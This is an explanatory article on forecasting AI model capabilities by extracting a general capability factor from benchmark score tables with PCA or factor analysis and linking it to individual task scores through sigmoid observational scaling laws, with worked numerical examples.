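# Using a general capability factor from many benchmarks to forecast what AI models can do

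## Why forecasters want one scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It gives each AI model a score, usually between 0 and 100%, which in the simplest case is the share of tasks the model got right. MMLU, for instance, covers general knowledge, GSM8K covers mathematics and HumanEval covers programming. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025.

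AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming too. Researchers can therefore summarise most of the variation in scores with one number per model, or a few, called capability factors. Forecasters use these factors as a scale for comparing models, and try to predict how a stronger model that nobody has built yet would score on a particular task. Much of the interest comes from people worried about dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks.

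### Why a straight line through the scores fails

The obvious way to forecast a benchmark score, extending a straight line through past scores, can quickly give impossible results above 100% or below 0%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests models on real-world tasks that involve many steps and tools, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the success rate rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in April 2026. Another rise of about 57 points would bring the score to about 135%, and extending the line backwards by the same interval would give an earlier model a score of −37%.

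Forecasters usually replace the line with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its inverse is the logit, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches out scores near 0 and 1. Scores of 10%, 50% and 90% have logits of about −2.2, 0 and 2.2. On the logit scale, the distance from 10% to 50% is therefore the same as from 50% to 90%, and the distance from 90% to 99% is slightly larger, even though the score rises by only nine percentage points.

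Converting the scores to logits makes the straight line usable again. The two Terminal-Bench scores have logits of about −1.4 and 1.2. Another step of the same size gives 3.8, which the sigmoid converts back to 98%, a possible score. Two points are too few to establish a trend, though, and the real next score could be quite different.

The logit can't fix saturation, which happens when models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. On a 200-question test, scores of 97% and 98% differ by only two questions. The logit makes this worse because it stretches a one-point gap near 97% to about ten times the size of a one-point gap near 50%, so a couple of lucky answers can move the forecast.

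To see how common the problem is, Akhtar and colleagues compared the best model with the fifth best on each of 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the two scores by its standard error, which is the noise expected from a test of that size, and called the ratio R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which reaches 1 when the gap disappears. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count is probably too high for saturation in the sense used here, because the index is also high when the top five models have similarly low scores. Akhtar and colleagues classed 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old as saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. This trend with age was weak, but age and the number of test questions were the two most consistent predictors in their joint analysis. Keeping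 the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

Models may get close to the maximum score on a benchmark within a couple of years, after which forecasters can no longer extend a curve fitted to it. A scale that pools many benchmarks can stay useful for longer than any one of them, provided that new benchmarks are added as models max out the old ones.

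### Thresholds and warning time

Forecasts matter most when a score indicates a dangerous ability. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. In an example from a template by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the risk becomes unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures once a model can carry out cyberattacks of a specified sophistication on its own.

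Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show why timing matters. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. (The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.) That promise is hard to keep without some idea of when the next level will arrive. Testing a finished model would be too late if the safeguards take months to build. Governments have a similar interest, since GovAI reports that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

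AI capabilities can improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on British government tests of models released up to October 2025, puts average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by the end of the period. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Someone who saw only the early 2024 result might have expected this progress to take much longer.

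### What to put on the horizontal axis

An S-curve needs a horizontal axis, and the simplest choice is the release date, which the UK AI Security Institute uses to present its results. Using the date requires no knowledge of how a developer built the model. But the date provides very little information, since a small, cheap model and a company's flagship can come out on the same day. The institute therefore tracks only the best score so far. A forecaster can extend this record of the frontier only by assuming that investment and research will continue at the same pace. The institute warns against reading its report as a forecast.

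Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, looks like a better choice. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) used in training. By this estimate, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens uses 6 × 10²² FLOP. The main advantage of training compute is that developers choose it in advance, so forecasters can place a model on the axis while it is still only planned.

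One early forecast, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), started from the published scores of eight of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which differed in size, on tasks grouped into 11 categories. Because guessing earns points on many of these tasks, Finnveden first rescaled the scores to put chance at 0 and the maximum at 1. For example, guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.2.

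Finnveden plotted the scores against the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, rather than directly against compute. All eight models had been trained on the same 300 billion tokens, an inefficiently large amount of data, so their compute would have been a misleading guide to what a well-planned training run could do. Finnveden then converted the loss into compute using published formulas for how loss falls with model size and data.

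Most categories improved at similar rates, and Finnveden fitted both straight lines and sigmoids to them. The lines would probably reach milestones above 90% too early, since progress ought to slow down before then. The sigmoids were a better middle guess, though Finnveden suspected they were somewhat pessimistic because the points so far looked quite straight. Neither curve fitted some tasks well. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose sharply. On ANLI, a set of questions written by people to fool language models, scores had barely begun to rise even for the largest model.

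*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* describes a difficulty that applies to every forecast of this type. With noisy data, it's hard to say where an S-curve will bend unless many of the points lie beyond the bend. But a forecast of a dangerous ability is most valuable while scores are still low, before those points are available.

Owen (2024) also fitted curves of benchmark scores against compute, and found aggregate scores easier to predict than scores on single tasks. This is roughly what we would expect if the quirks of single tasks cancel out in an average, and it supports using a common scale. It is less helpful for forecasting a particular task, since scores on that task can depart from the trend even when the average follows its curve.

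Owen used public models from several families, a family being a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at different sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out the trouble with this: families may differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. One family learns mostly from computer code, another from synthetic text, and a later one may simply have a better recipe. If we adapt their notation from errors to scores, the compute curve for a task is

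logit(score) ≈ β_f · log(C) + α_f

where the small f means that each family has its own slope β and its own starting point α. A curve from one family therefore can't be carried over to another. Fitting each family separately is not much of a way out either, because a typical family offers only three to five models, and two unknown numbers have to come out of those few points.

The other problem is that outsiders often don't know C. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that researchers have no estimate of training compute for half of the notable models, and that most of the gaps are for leading models. Almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude estimate, and no leading model on Ritchie's timeline has a figure directly from the company. The estimates that exist can be off by as much as a factor of 30. On the logarithmic axis these forecasts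 use, that error is about three quarters as long as a hundredfold increase in compute.

Disclosure seems unlikely to improve on its own. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The list of companies and the criteria also changed, so not all of the drop reflects a change in behaviour. Training compute was among the most opaque topics. AI21 Labs reported a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, then stopped disclosing its compute. The formula 6ND doesn't help with the leading models because, as Lynch notes, the largest companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes too.

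Regulators have more access, but they also have trouble comparing models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In a letter among the *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice say they had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, those whose models match or exceed the most advanced ones. They add that the compute threshold suited a time when it applied to a handful of models, and may soon stop being suitable. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, support them. Epoch dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, to February 2025. If trends continue, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, which makes a fixed amount of compute an increasingly poor guide to which models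 are the most capable.

The remaining option is the capability factor, which a forecaster can estimate from a model's scores on a reasonable set of benchmarks without knowing how the developer trained it. Ruan and colleagues could therefore use around 100 public models from many families and include GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI never published. They call the result an observational scaling law, which is a curve fitted across existing public models that predicts a task score from capability factors instead of compute. Including more models also puts more points along the curve, which helps forecasters find the bend.

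A single scale requires comparable scores. If one developer allows its model five attempts at each question and another allows one, the two models have in effect taken different tests. To avoid such differences, Ruan and colleagues took their scores from standardised leaderboards where they could. The factor also depends on which benchmarks go into it. But I think the biggest problem for any forecaster is that a future model has no scores yet.

 

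The forecaster therefore still needs compute or dates to predict the factor of the next model. Within a model family, compute works fairly well, since Ruan and colleagues found that the main factor rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Across the whole field, forecasters can follow the factor of the best models over time, as people do with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI fits to several dozen benchmarks. Either way, the forecaster uses one projection for every task, which saves work but makes all the forecasts wrong if the projection is wrong.

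### From a table of scores to a forecast

The forecaster starts with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. They compute the factor from this table, usually with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. They then fit a sigmoid that relates the factor to the score on the task of interest. To predict a future model's score, they estimate its factor and read the score off the curve. When the model comes out, they can compare the prediction with the actual score.

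As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fitted curve is logit(score) = −2.2 + 1.1 × factor. A model with a factor of 0 then scores 10%, a factor of 2 gives 50%, and a factor of 4 gives 90%. The best model today has a factor of 2, and the forecaster expects 3 for next year's model, so the predicted score is 75%. The model arrives and scores 60%. If its factor is about 2.4, the curve was accurate and the forecaster overestimated general progress. If its factor is 3, the forecaster was right about general progress, but the curve predicted too high a score on this task.

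## Extracting the factor from a table of scores

The forecasting example started with each model's factor already known, but researchers have to compute it, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). In the founding case for AI forecasting, Ruan and colleagues used a table with one row for each of 77 base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families and ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. The eight columns held scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, three tests of common sense (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande), TruthfulQA and the multilingual XWinograd.

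### Computing PC-1 step by step

Researchers normally begin by standardising each column of scores. They subtract the column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean. A standardised score of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above the table's average on any benchmark. Without this step, benchmarks with widely spread scores would have the most influence on the factor. In Ruan and colleagues' table, HellaSwag scores run from 27% to 89%, but TruthfulQA scores run only from 32% to 60%. Ruan and colleagues subtracted the means but did not divide by the standard deviations, because most of their scores were already on a scale from 0 to 1. HellaSwag therefore influences their PC-1 more than it would have after standardising.

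PCA also needs a number in every cell, and real tables have gaps. Filling each gap with the column's mean is easy, but it treats a strong model as average on every benchmark it hasn't been tested on. Ruan and colleagues started with the means, ran PCA on the filled table, and replaced each guess with the score implied by the model's PC-1. They repeated this until the guesses stopped changing, for at most 1,000 rounds. Less than 1% of their scores were missing, so the method made little difference to their results.

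The factor itself is a weighted sum of a model's standardised scores z on the p benchmarks:

PC-1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_p z_p

PCA finds the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variance without limit by making the weights bigger. Here is a small example with invented scores.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | PC-1 |
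|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 20% | −1.9 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 10% | −1.4 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 30% | −0.4 |
| D | 70% | 60% | 40% | 1.3 |
| E | 80% | 80% | 50% | 2.5 |

The three benchmarks correlate strongly, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.92, and the best weights are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57. Model E has standardised scores of 1.41, 1.53 and 1.41, so its PC-1 is 0.59 × 1.41 + 0.57 × 1.53 + 0.57 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Because the weights are so similar, PC-1 is nearly proportional to the average of the standardised scores.

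Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), so the three benchmarks have a total variance of 3. PC-1 has a variance of 2.76, so it explains 2.76/3, or 92%, of the total.

Even when PC-1 explains a high share of the variance, it can leave large errors on single benchmarks. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and PC-1 explains 80% of their variance. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 20, or about 9 points. A forecaster who knew a model's PC-1 score exactly would still often miss its benchmark score by 9 points or more.

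PCA can extract further components. PC-2 is the weighted sum with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with PC-1, PC-3 must be uncorrelated with both, and so on until the components together explain 100% of the variance. In the example, PC-2 explains about 6% and mainly contrasts maths with coding. Model B scores high on it because it is better at maths than at coding, even though it is weak at both. Later components are typically contrasts like this one. When all the weights in PC-1 are positive, every later component must have both positive and negative weights, so it measures a model's relative strengths more than its overall level.

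A model's PC-1 score also depends on which other models are in the table. A score of 0 means average for this table, so adding ten strong models would lower the scores of all the others. To place a new model on an existing scale, a forecaster has to keep the old means and weights. Ruan and colleagues did this in their tests. They computed the components from the weaker models alone and applied the same formula to the stronger ones, so that no information about the models they wanted to predict could leak into the scale.

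### How much one factor explains

In Ruan and colleagues' table, PC-1 explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three components together explained about 97%. They read PC-1 as general capability, since it was a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. They called PC-2 reasoning ability because it emphasised mathematics and coding, and PC-3 programming ability. For a separate set of models trained to follow instructions, three components explained 98.6%. The names of the later components need some care, because a high PC-2 marks a model that reasons well for its general level, which could still be a poor reasoner. Ruan and colleagues acknowledged that negative weights make components harder to interpret, and also tried a method that excludes them.

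Other researchers got different numbers. Ruan and colleagues cite an analysis by Ilić in which a single factor explained 85% of the performance on two leaderboards. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They named these comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and together the three explained 82% of performance.

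It's tempting to take a figure like 80% or 85% as a discovery about the nature of AI models. But it follows almost entirely from how strongly the benchmarks correlate. Suppose all p benchmarks correlate with one another at the same value r. No benchmark then deserves more weight than any other, so each gets 1/√p. The variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (p − 1)r, and dividing by the total variance p gives the share:

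share of PC-1 = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Center for AI Safety, provides a good test of the formula. The researchers used 12 benchmarks, standardised the columns and took PC-1 as each model's capability score. For their 26 chat models, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675. From that average and the number of benchmarks, the formula puts PC-1's share of the variance at (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70.2%. The reported share was 70.8%.

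Real correlations are never all equal, and PCA can increase PC-1's share by giving more weight to benchmarks that correlate with many others. With the average correlation in place of r, the formula therefore gives the lowest share that PC-1 can have. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists the average correlation and PC-1's share for four benchmarks in successive periods. The share was 92% when the average correlation was 0.90 and 80% when it was 0.73, and both match the formula. In the latest period the average was 0.43, for which the formula gives 57%, but the actual share was 64% because the correlations were more uneven.

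The formula also shows why shares from tables with different numbers of benchmarks aren't directly comparable. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, PC-1's share is 62.5% with four benchmarks and 50.5% with a hundred. Even with no correlation, PC-1 would account for a quarter of the variance in a table of four. A high share from a handful of benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a common factor than the same share from a hundred.

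This makes Burnell and colleagues' results look less like an exception. Their tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component of their table would explain at least 58% of the variance. Their largest factor explained only 33% because they rotated the factors, redistributing the shared variance so that each factor would match a recognisable group of tasks. The rotation allowed the factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The same table could therefore be described by one large component or by three overlapping abilities.

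### Factor analysis and the error in each benchmark

Burnell and colleagues used factor analysis, an older method that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. It starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor f, the standardised score on benchmark j is

z_j = l_j f + e_j

where the weight l_j expresses how strongly the factor affects the benchmark. The term e_j is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark, such as confusing wording, wrong answers in the key, or a format that some models handle badly. Factor analysis estimates the size of this error separately for each benchmark and tries to explain only what the benchmarks share. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that PCA in effect sets all these errors to zero. It has nowhere else to put a benchmark's quirks, so some of them end up in the components.

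If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, a single factor explains exactly r of the variance. For Ren and colleagues' 12 benchmarks it would explain 67.5%, against 70.2% for PC-1. The gap is (1 − r)/p, where p is the number of benchmarks, so it shrinks as benchmarks are added. With four benchmarks and the same correlation, it would be 8 percentage points. The choice of method hardly affects the ranking of models when there are many benchmarks, but it can when there are few.

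Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, fitted a more elaborate factor model to 591 models and 12 tests, most of which they assembled from subjects in MMLU. Their general factor explained 66% of the variance, well below the 85% in Ilić's own analysis. The average correlation was 0.73, so PC-1 would have explained at least 75% of the variance in the same table. Benchmark error accounts for part of the difference. The rest arises because they gave the knowledge and reading tests an additional factor, and let three pairs of very similar tests share variance that the other tests lacked. They also compared their result with human intelligence tests, where a general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance.

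Kearns built a statistical model that includes both benchmark errors and an effect of AI model size on capabilities. It predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fit more accurately than the PCA-based approach of Ruan and colleagues. Because the comparison changes two things at once, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from modelling the errors.

### Choosing the number of factors

PCA returns as many components as the table allows, and the later ones may be pure noise. The Kaiser criterion, an old rule of thumb, keeps a component if its variance is above 1, which means it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. But chance correlations can push a component's variance above 1 even in random data, especially when there are few models.

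Parallel analysis deals with this by comparing the real table with random ones. The researcher generates several hundred tables of the same size filled with random numbers, runs PCA on each, and records how large the components get by chance. A real component counts only if it is larger than, say, 95% of its random counterparts. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses a formula for a similar purpose. It counts the components whose variance exceeds (1 + √(p/n))², where p is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models, and treats the count as a lower limit on the number of separate capabilities. There may be others that no benchmark in the table measures, or on which the models barely differ.

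The threshold depends heavily on the number of models. Krakauer's latest period contained only four models, scored on four benchmarks, which Krakauer says is too few models to confirm a second factor. PC-2 had a variance of 1.88 in that period, which passes the Kaiser criterion, but the formula gives a threshold of 4 for a table of that size. That is the variance of the entire table, so no component could have passed.

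Comparing components with those from random data can miss real factors when PC-1 is very large. For a standardised table the size of Ruan and colleagues', the threshold is a variance of 1.75. If PC-1 takes 80% of the total variance of 8, the other components share only 1.6, so none of them can reach the threshold, even if it reflects a real factor. Finding one factor in such a table is therefore good evidence that the first factor exists, but very little evidence about whether there is a second. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports such a result. Its parallel analysis of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks pointed to a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

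Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis indicated one factor for their table, but models with one and two factors both fitted the correlations poorly. They note that parallel analysis gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases. Burnell and colleagues chose their three factors with the Hull method, which picks the point where adding a factor no longer improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Their model also fitted poorly by the usual standards. They attributed this to having only 29 language models, and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples.

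Forecasters can also keep however many components predict best. Ruan and colleagues settled on three partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. This standard seems more relevant to forecasting, since a component that explains 3% of the variance in the table may matter a great deal for one task.

### How the table affects the result

The share of variance that PC-1 explains depends heavily on the range of models in the table. If a table mixes tiny old models with large new ones, the old models do badly on everything and the new ones do well on everything, which raises all the correlations. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, PC-1 explained 90% of the variance in the raw scores, but only 77% after Krakauer removed the part of each score that the release date could predict. On four benchmarks, PC-1 explained 93% for 22 models from all periods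 together. Within single periods, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the next half-year, and then to 64% once models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. Each period contains only four to eight models, so the decline is suggestive at best. Still, one factor will probably explain less of the variation among next year's leading models than it does in a table that goes back to GPT-2-sized models.

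Mixing types of model can add a factor. Burnell and colleagues' table contained both base models and models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. Ruan and colleagues analysed the two types separately and had no benchmark of next-word prediction, so this split was very unlikely to appear in their table.

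The choice of benchmarks matters for similar reasons. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) observes that scores in college chemistry and high-school chemistry tend to be correlated. The scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU are nearly low-rank, meaning that a few components reproduce most of the table. This is not very surprising, since the subjects are all parts of a single test. The same pattern is more informative in a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. In Ilić and Gignac's table, the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so including all three is almost the same as counting one test three times. Benchmarks this similar pull PC-1 towards whatever they measure.

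Near-copies among the models are also a problem, since anyone can publish a slightly altered version of an open model. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded most of them as too similar to others. They got much the same results with looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models.

Some benchmarks don't follow the general trend. Among the Pythia models in Ruan and colleagues' table, the smallest scores 48% on TruthfulQA and the largest scores 33%. If the table had more benchmarks like this, PC-1 would explain a smaller share of the variance.

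Filling gaps becomes risky when there are many of them. Guesses from column means weaken the correlations, which makes PC-1 appear to explain less of the variance than it does. Guesses from PC-1 inflate that share, because the filled cells fit PC-1 perfectly. The gaps are also not random, since developers test new models on new benchmarks and rarely run the old ones.

Finally, PCA assumes linear relationships, but scores level off as they approach 0 or 100%. Converting them to logits first can straighten the relationships, but the logit of 0 is minus infinity, and all four models of the XGLM family score exactly 0 on HumanEval. The researcher has to replace such scores with a small positive number, and the choice of number affects the factor. Kearns also corrected for guessing with the formula log((s − c)/(1 − s)), where s is the score and c is the score expected from guessing. For questions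 with four options c is 0.25, and some of the weakest models in Ruan and colleagues' table score slightly below that on MMLU, where the formula is undefined. Ruan and colleagues avoided these difficulties by extracting their components from the raw scores and using the S-curve only afterwards, for the task they wanted to predict.

### Newer tests on larger tables

The most thorough recent test is *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including many agentic ones that didn't exist when Ruan and colleagues did their work. They found only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, or 23%. About four in five of these came from the models' own developers, and the rest came from leaderboards and other third parties. To limit the influence of near-copies, they kept one setting per model and one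 version of each family of benchmarks.

Researchers hid some of the known scores, predicted them using one factor, then two, then more, and compared the errors. Two factors had the lowest error, both with raw scores and with logits. More factors made the predictions worse, presumably because they fitted noise in the visible scores. With logits, two factors also worked best for predicting newer models' scores from those of older models. This test is less likely to favor too many factors than the share of variance explained, because a factor that only describes the known scores doesn't help predict the hidden ones.

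Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for parts of the table without any gaps, where they could run PCA with no guesses.

| Benchmarks | Models | Share of PC-1 | Share of PC-1 and PC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The hidden scores are better evidence than these shares. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks are used, so two components are bound to explain much of the variation. The sub-table with 42 models avoids this problem, but it has only four benchmarks.

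In the completed table, all 133 benchmarks had positive weights in PC-1. The weights ranged from 0.042 to 0.097, and equal weights would each be 0.087, so no benchmark or group of benchmarks dominates the component. PC-2 separated tests of coding and very long texts from tests of competition mathematics and web research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on PC-2 than the much newer GPT-5.5, so this component didn't rank models by strength. Researchers who applied PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index also found a second component, though theirs had more to do with which company made the model.

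To predict scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose a method that works in logits and adds two factors to an average level for each model and each benchmark, so it can use three numbers per model. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. In a more realistic test, they predicted scores for 27 models, using for each a table that predated its release plus five of its own scores. The median error was 4.8 points. These medians don't show how large the worst errors were, and the method still needs a few real scores from the new model.

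*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an even larger PC-1, which explains 95% of the variance in a table of cybersecurity scores and was the only component retained after a comparison with 500 random tables. But the table has 23 rows and 10 columns, and there were 10 models, so the columns appear to be the models and the rows the tasks, rather than the other way around. PC-1 would then mostly sort the tasks from easy to hard, and its large share of the variance would mean that the models find the same tasks difficult. That could be true even if the models were all equally good, and a capability factor would then have no differences in ability to measure.

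## Linking the factor to a single task

A capability factor gives a model's general level, and a forecaster still has to turn it into a score on a particular task. Ruan and colleagues do this with a sigmoid that they fit across all the models in their table:

score ≈ h · σ(β · S + α)

Here S is the list of a model's component scores, usually PC-1, PC-2 and PC-3. The list β contains one number per component, so β · S = β₁ × PC-1 + β₂ × PC-2 + β₃ × PC-3. A large β₁ means that the task score rises steeply with general capability. The constant α shifts the whole curve and is lower for harder tasks. Unlike the parameters of the compute curve, β and α have no subscript f, because Ruan and colleagues assume that two models with the same component scores will do equally well on the task, even if they come from different families.

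The number h allows for points that weak models earn by luck. Ruan and colleagues actually fit the curve to errors rather than scores. As models get weaker, the sigmoid approaches 1 and the error approaches h, so the score never falls below 1 − h. Written for scores, with the signs of β and α reversed, the full equation is

score ≈ (1 − h) + h · σ(β · S + α)

They kept h between 0.8 and 1, which limits the floor to at most 20%. In most of their experiments the best value was 1, which removes the floor and makes the two equations the same.

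To fit the law, a researcher extracts the components, rescales the task scores to a 0–1 range, and numerically finds the β, α and h that minimise the sum of squared errors. Very weak models have little influence on this sum. If a model scores 1% and the curve predicts 3%, the squared error is only 0.0004, even though the scores are more than one unit apart on the logit scale.

### Which benchmarks matter for a task

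Because each component is itself a weighted sum of benchmark scores, a researcher can convert β into one weight per benchmark. Take Persian QA, a set of questions in Persian from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The fitted curve is

logit(score) = 2.86 × PC-1 + 3.18 × PC-2 − 0.19 × PC-3 − 5.26

GSM8K gets the largest weight of any benchmark (2.89), followed by MMLU (2.08), and TruthfulQA gets the smallest (0.36). If a model gained ten percentage points on GSM8K and nothing else changed, its logit on Persian QA would rise by 0.29.

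These weights are easy to overinterpret. For three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far is 34.27 on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to in several languages. Winogrande, a similar test in English, gets −7.96. The large weight isn't good evidence that resolving pronouns in several languages helps with subtraction, because the benchmarks correlate so strongly that very different sets of weights can fit the same scores about equally well. Most of XWinograd's weight comes from PC-3, which varies little between models and has a coefficient of 39.55 on this task. The weights are more believable when they make sense and recur across tasks.

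### Restating ability as compute

PC-1 has no natural unit, so a value of 0.4 tells a reader very little. Ruan and colleagues therefore translate their results back into training compute, using a second relation that holds within a family f:

S ≈ θ_f · log(C) + ν_f

The slope θ_f measures how efficiently the family turns compute into capability, and ν_f is its starting point. Compute explains more than 90% of the variance in PC-1 within each family. It explains much less for some later components. In the Qwen1.5 family, for example, it explains 8% of the variance in PC-2 and 4% in PC-3.

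If we put the second relation into the first, β · S + α becomes a straight line in log(C), with a slope w and a constant b for each family. Ruan and colleagues estimate w and b for Meta's Llama-2 models, then solve for the compute:

log(equivalent compute) = (β · S + α − b) / w

This is the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match the given model on the given task. It can be estimated even for a model whose real compute is secret.

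A model's Llama-2 equivalent can depend heavily on the task. Phi-2, a small model trained partly on synthetic text, used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. When I put its benchmark scores into the published formulas, its Llama-2 equivalent is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GSM8K problems solved with written-out reasoning, but only 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama-2 model, for three-digit subtraction. The first figure is about 15 times the second. Phi-2 is an extreme case, and Ruan and colleagues point out that its official compute figure leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

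The translation relabels the axis without changing any predicted score. The labels are less reliable for the strongest models. The table includes three Llama-2 models, the largest of which used ten times as much compute as the smallest, so any label beyond that range comes from extending a line through three points.

### Why forecasts from the start of the curve are fragile

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with a factor of 1 scores 10% on a task and a model with a factor of 2 scores 30%. The logits of these scores are −2.20 and −0.85, so the slope is 1.35 per unit of the factor. A model with a factor of 4 would have a logit of −0.85 + 2 × 1.35 = 1.85, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted score of 86%.

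| Score at factor 1 | Score at factor 2 | Logit slope | Forecast at factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 30% | 1.15 | 81% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.35 | 86% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.10 | 97% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 1.40 | 25% |

The first three forecasts differ by 16 points, but all predict that the stronger model will do well. The last two are less reliable because they depend on very low scores, as early warnings of dangerous abilities do. On a 200-question test, 0.5% and 1% are one and two correct answers, so a single lucky answer by the weaker model would cut the forecast from 25% to 8%.

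Adding more models reduces this noise but doesn't fully determine the curve's shape at its ends. If any model in the example with 10% and 30% can get 5% by luck, subtracting this floor makes the curve steeper and raises the forecast from 86% to 94%. If there is instead no floor but the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, no model can score above 90%, and the forecast falls from 86% to 80%. Ruan and colleagues' equation has a floor but no ceiling below 100%, so every curve that rises with capability eventually approaches 100%.

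### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to weak models and predicting the scores of strong ones. In the standard test, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model, then predicted the scores of the other 30.

Ruan and colleagues started with four BIG-Bench tasks: two-digit multiplication, three-digit subtraction, word unscrambling and Persian QA. Earlier researchers had called these tasks "emergent", meaning that small models score close to zero and larger ones suddenly do well. They suspected that the jumps were partly an illusion, because a smooth but steep sigmoid looks like a sudden leap when only five models are spread over a huge range of compute. Many of the 47 models were already almost perfect on the arithmetic tasks, which would have made the test trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered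 the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks behind the components.

They also predicted the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model sees examples with written-out reasoning and then reasons before it answers. They fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with this technique and another to scores without it. The gap between the curves is the predicted gain. A third curve added self-consistency, which samples five chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer.

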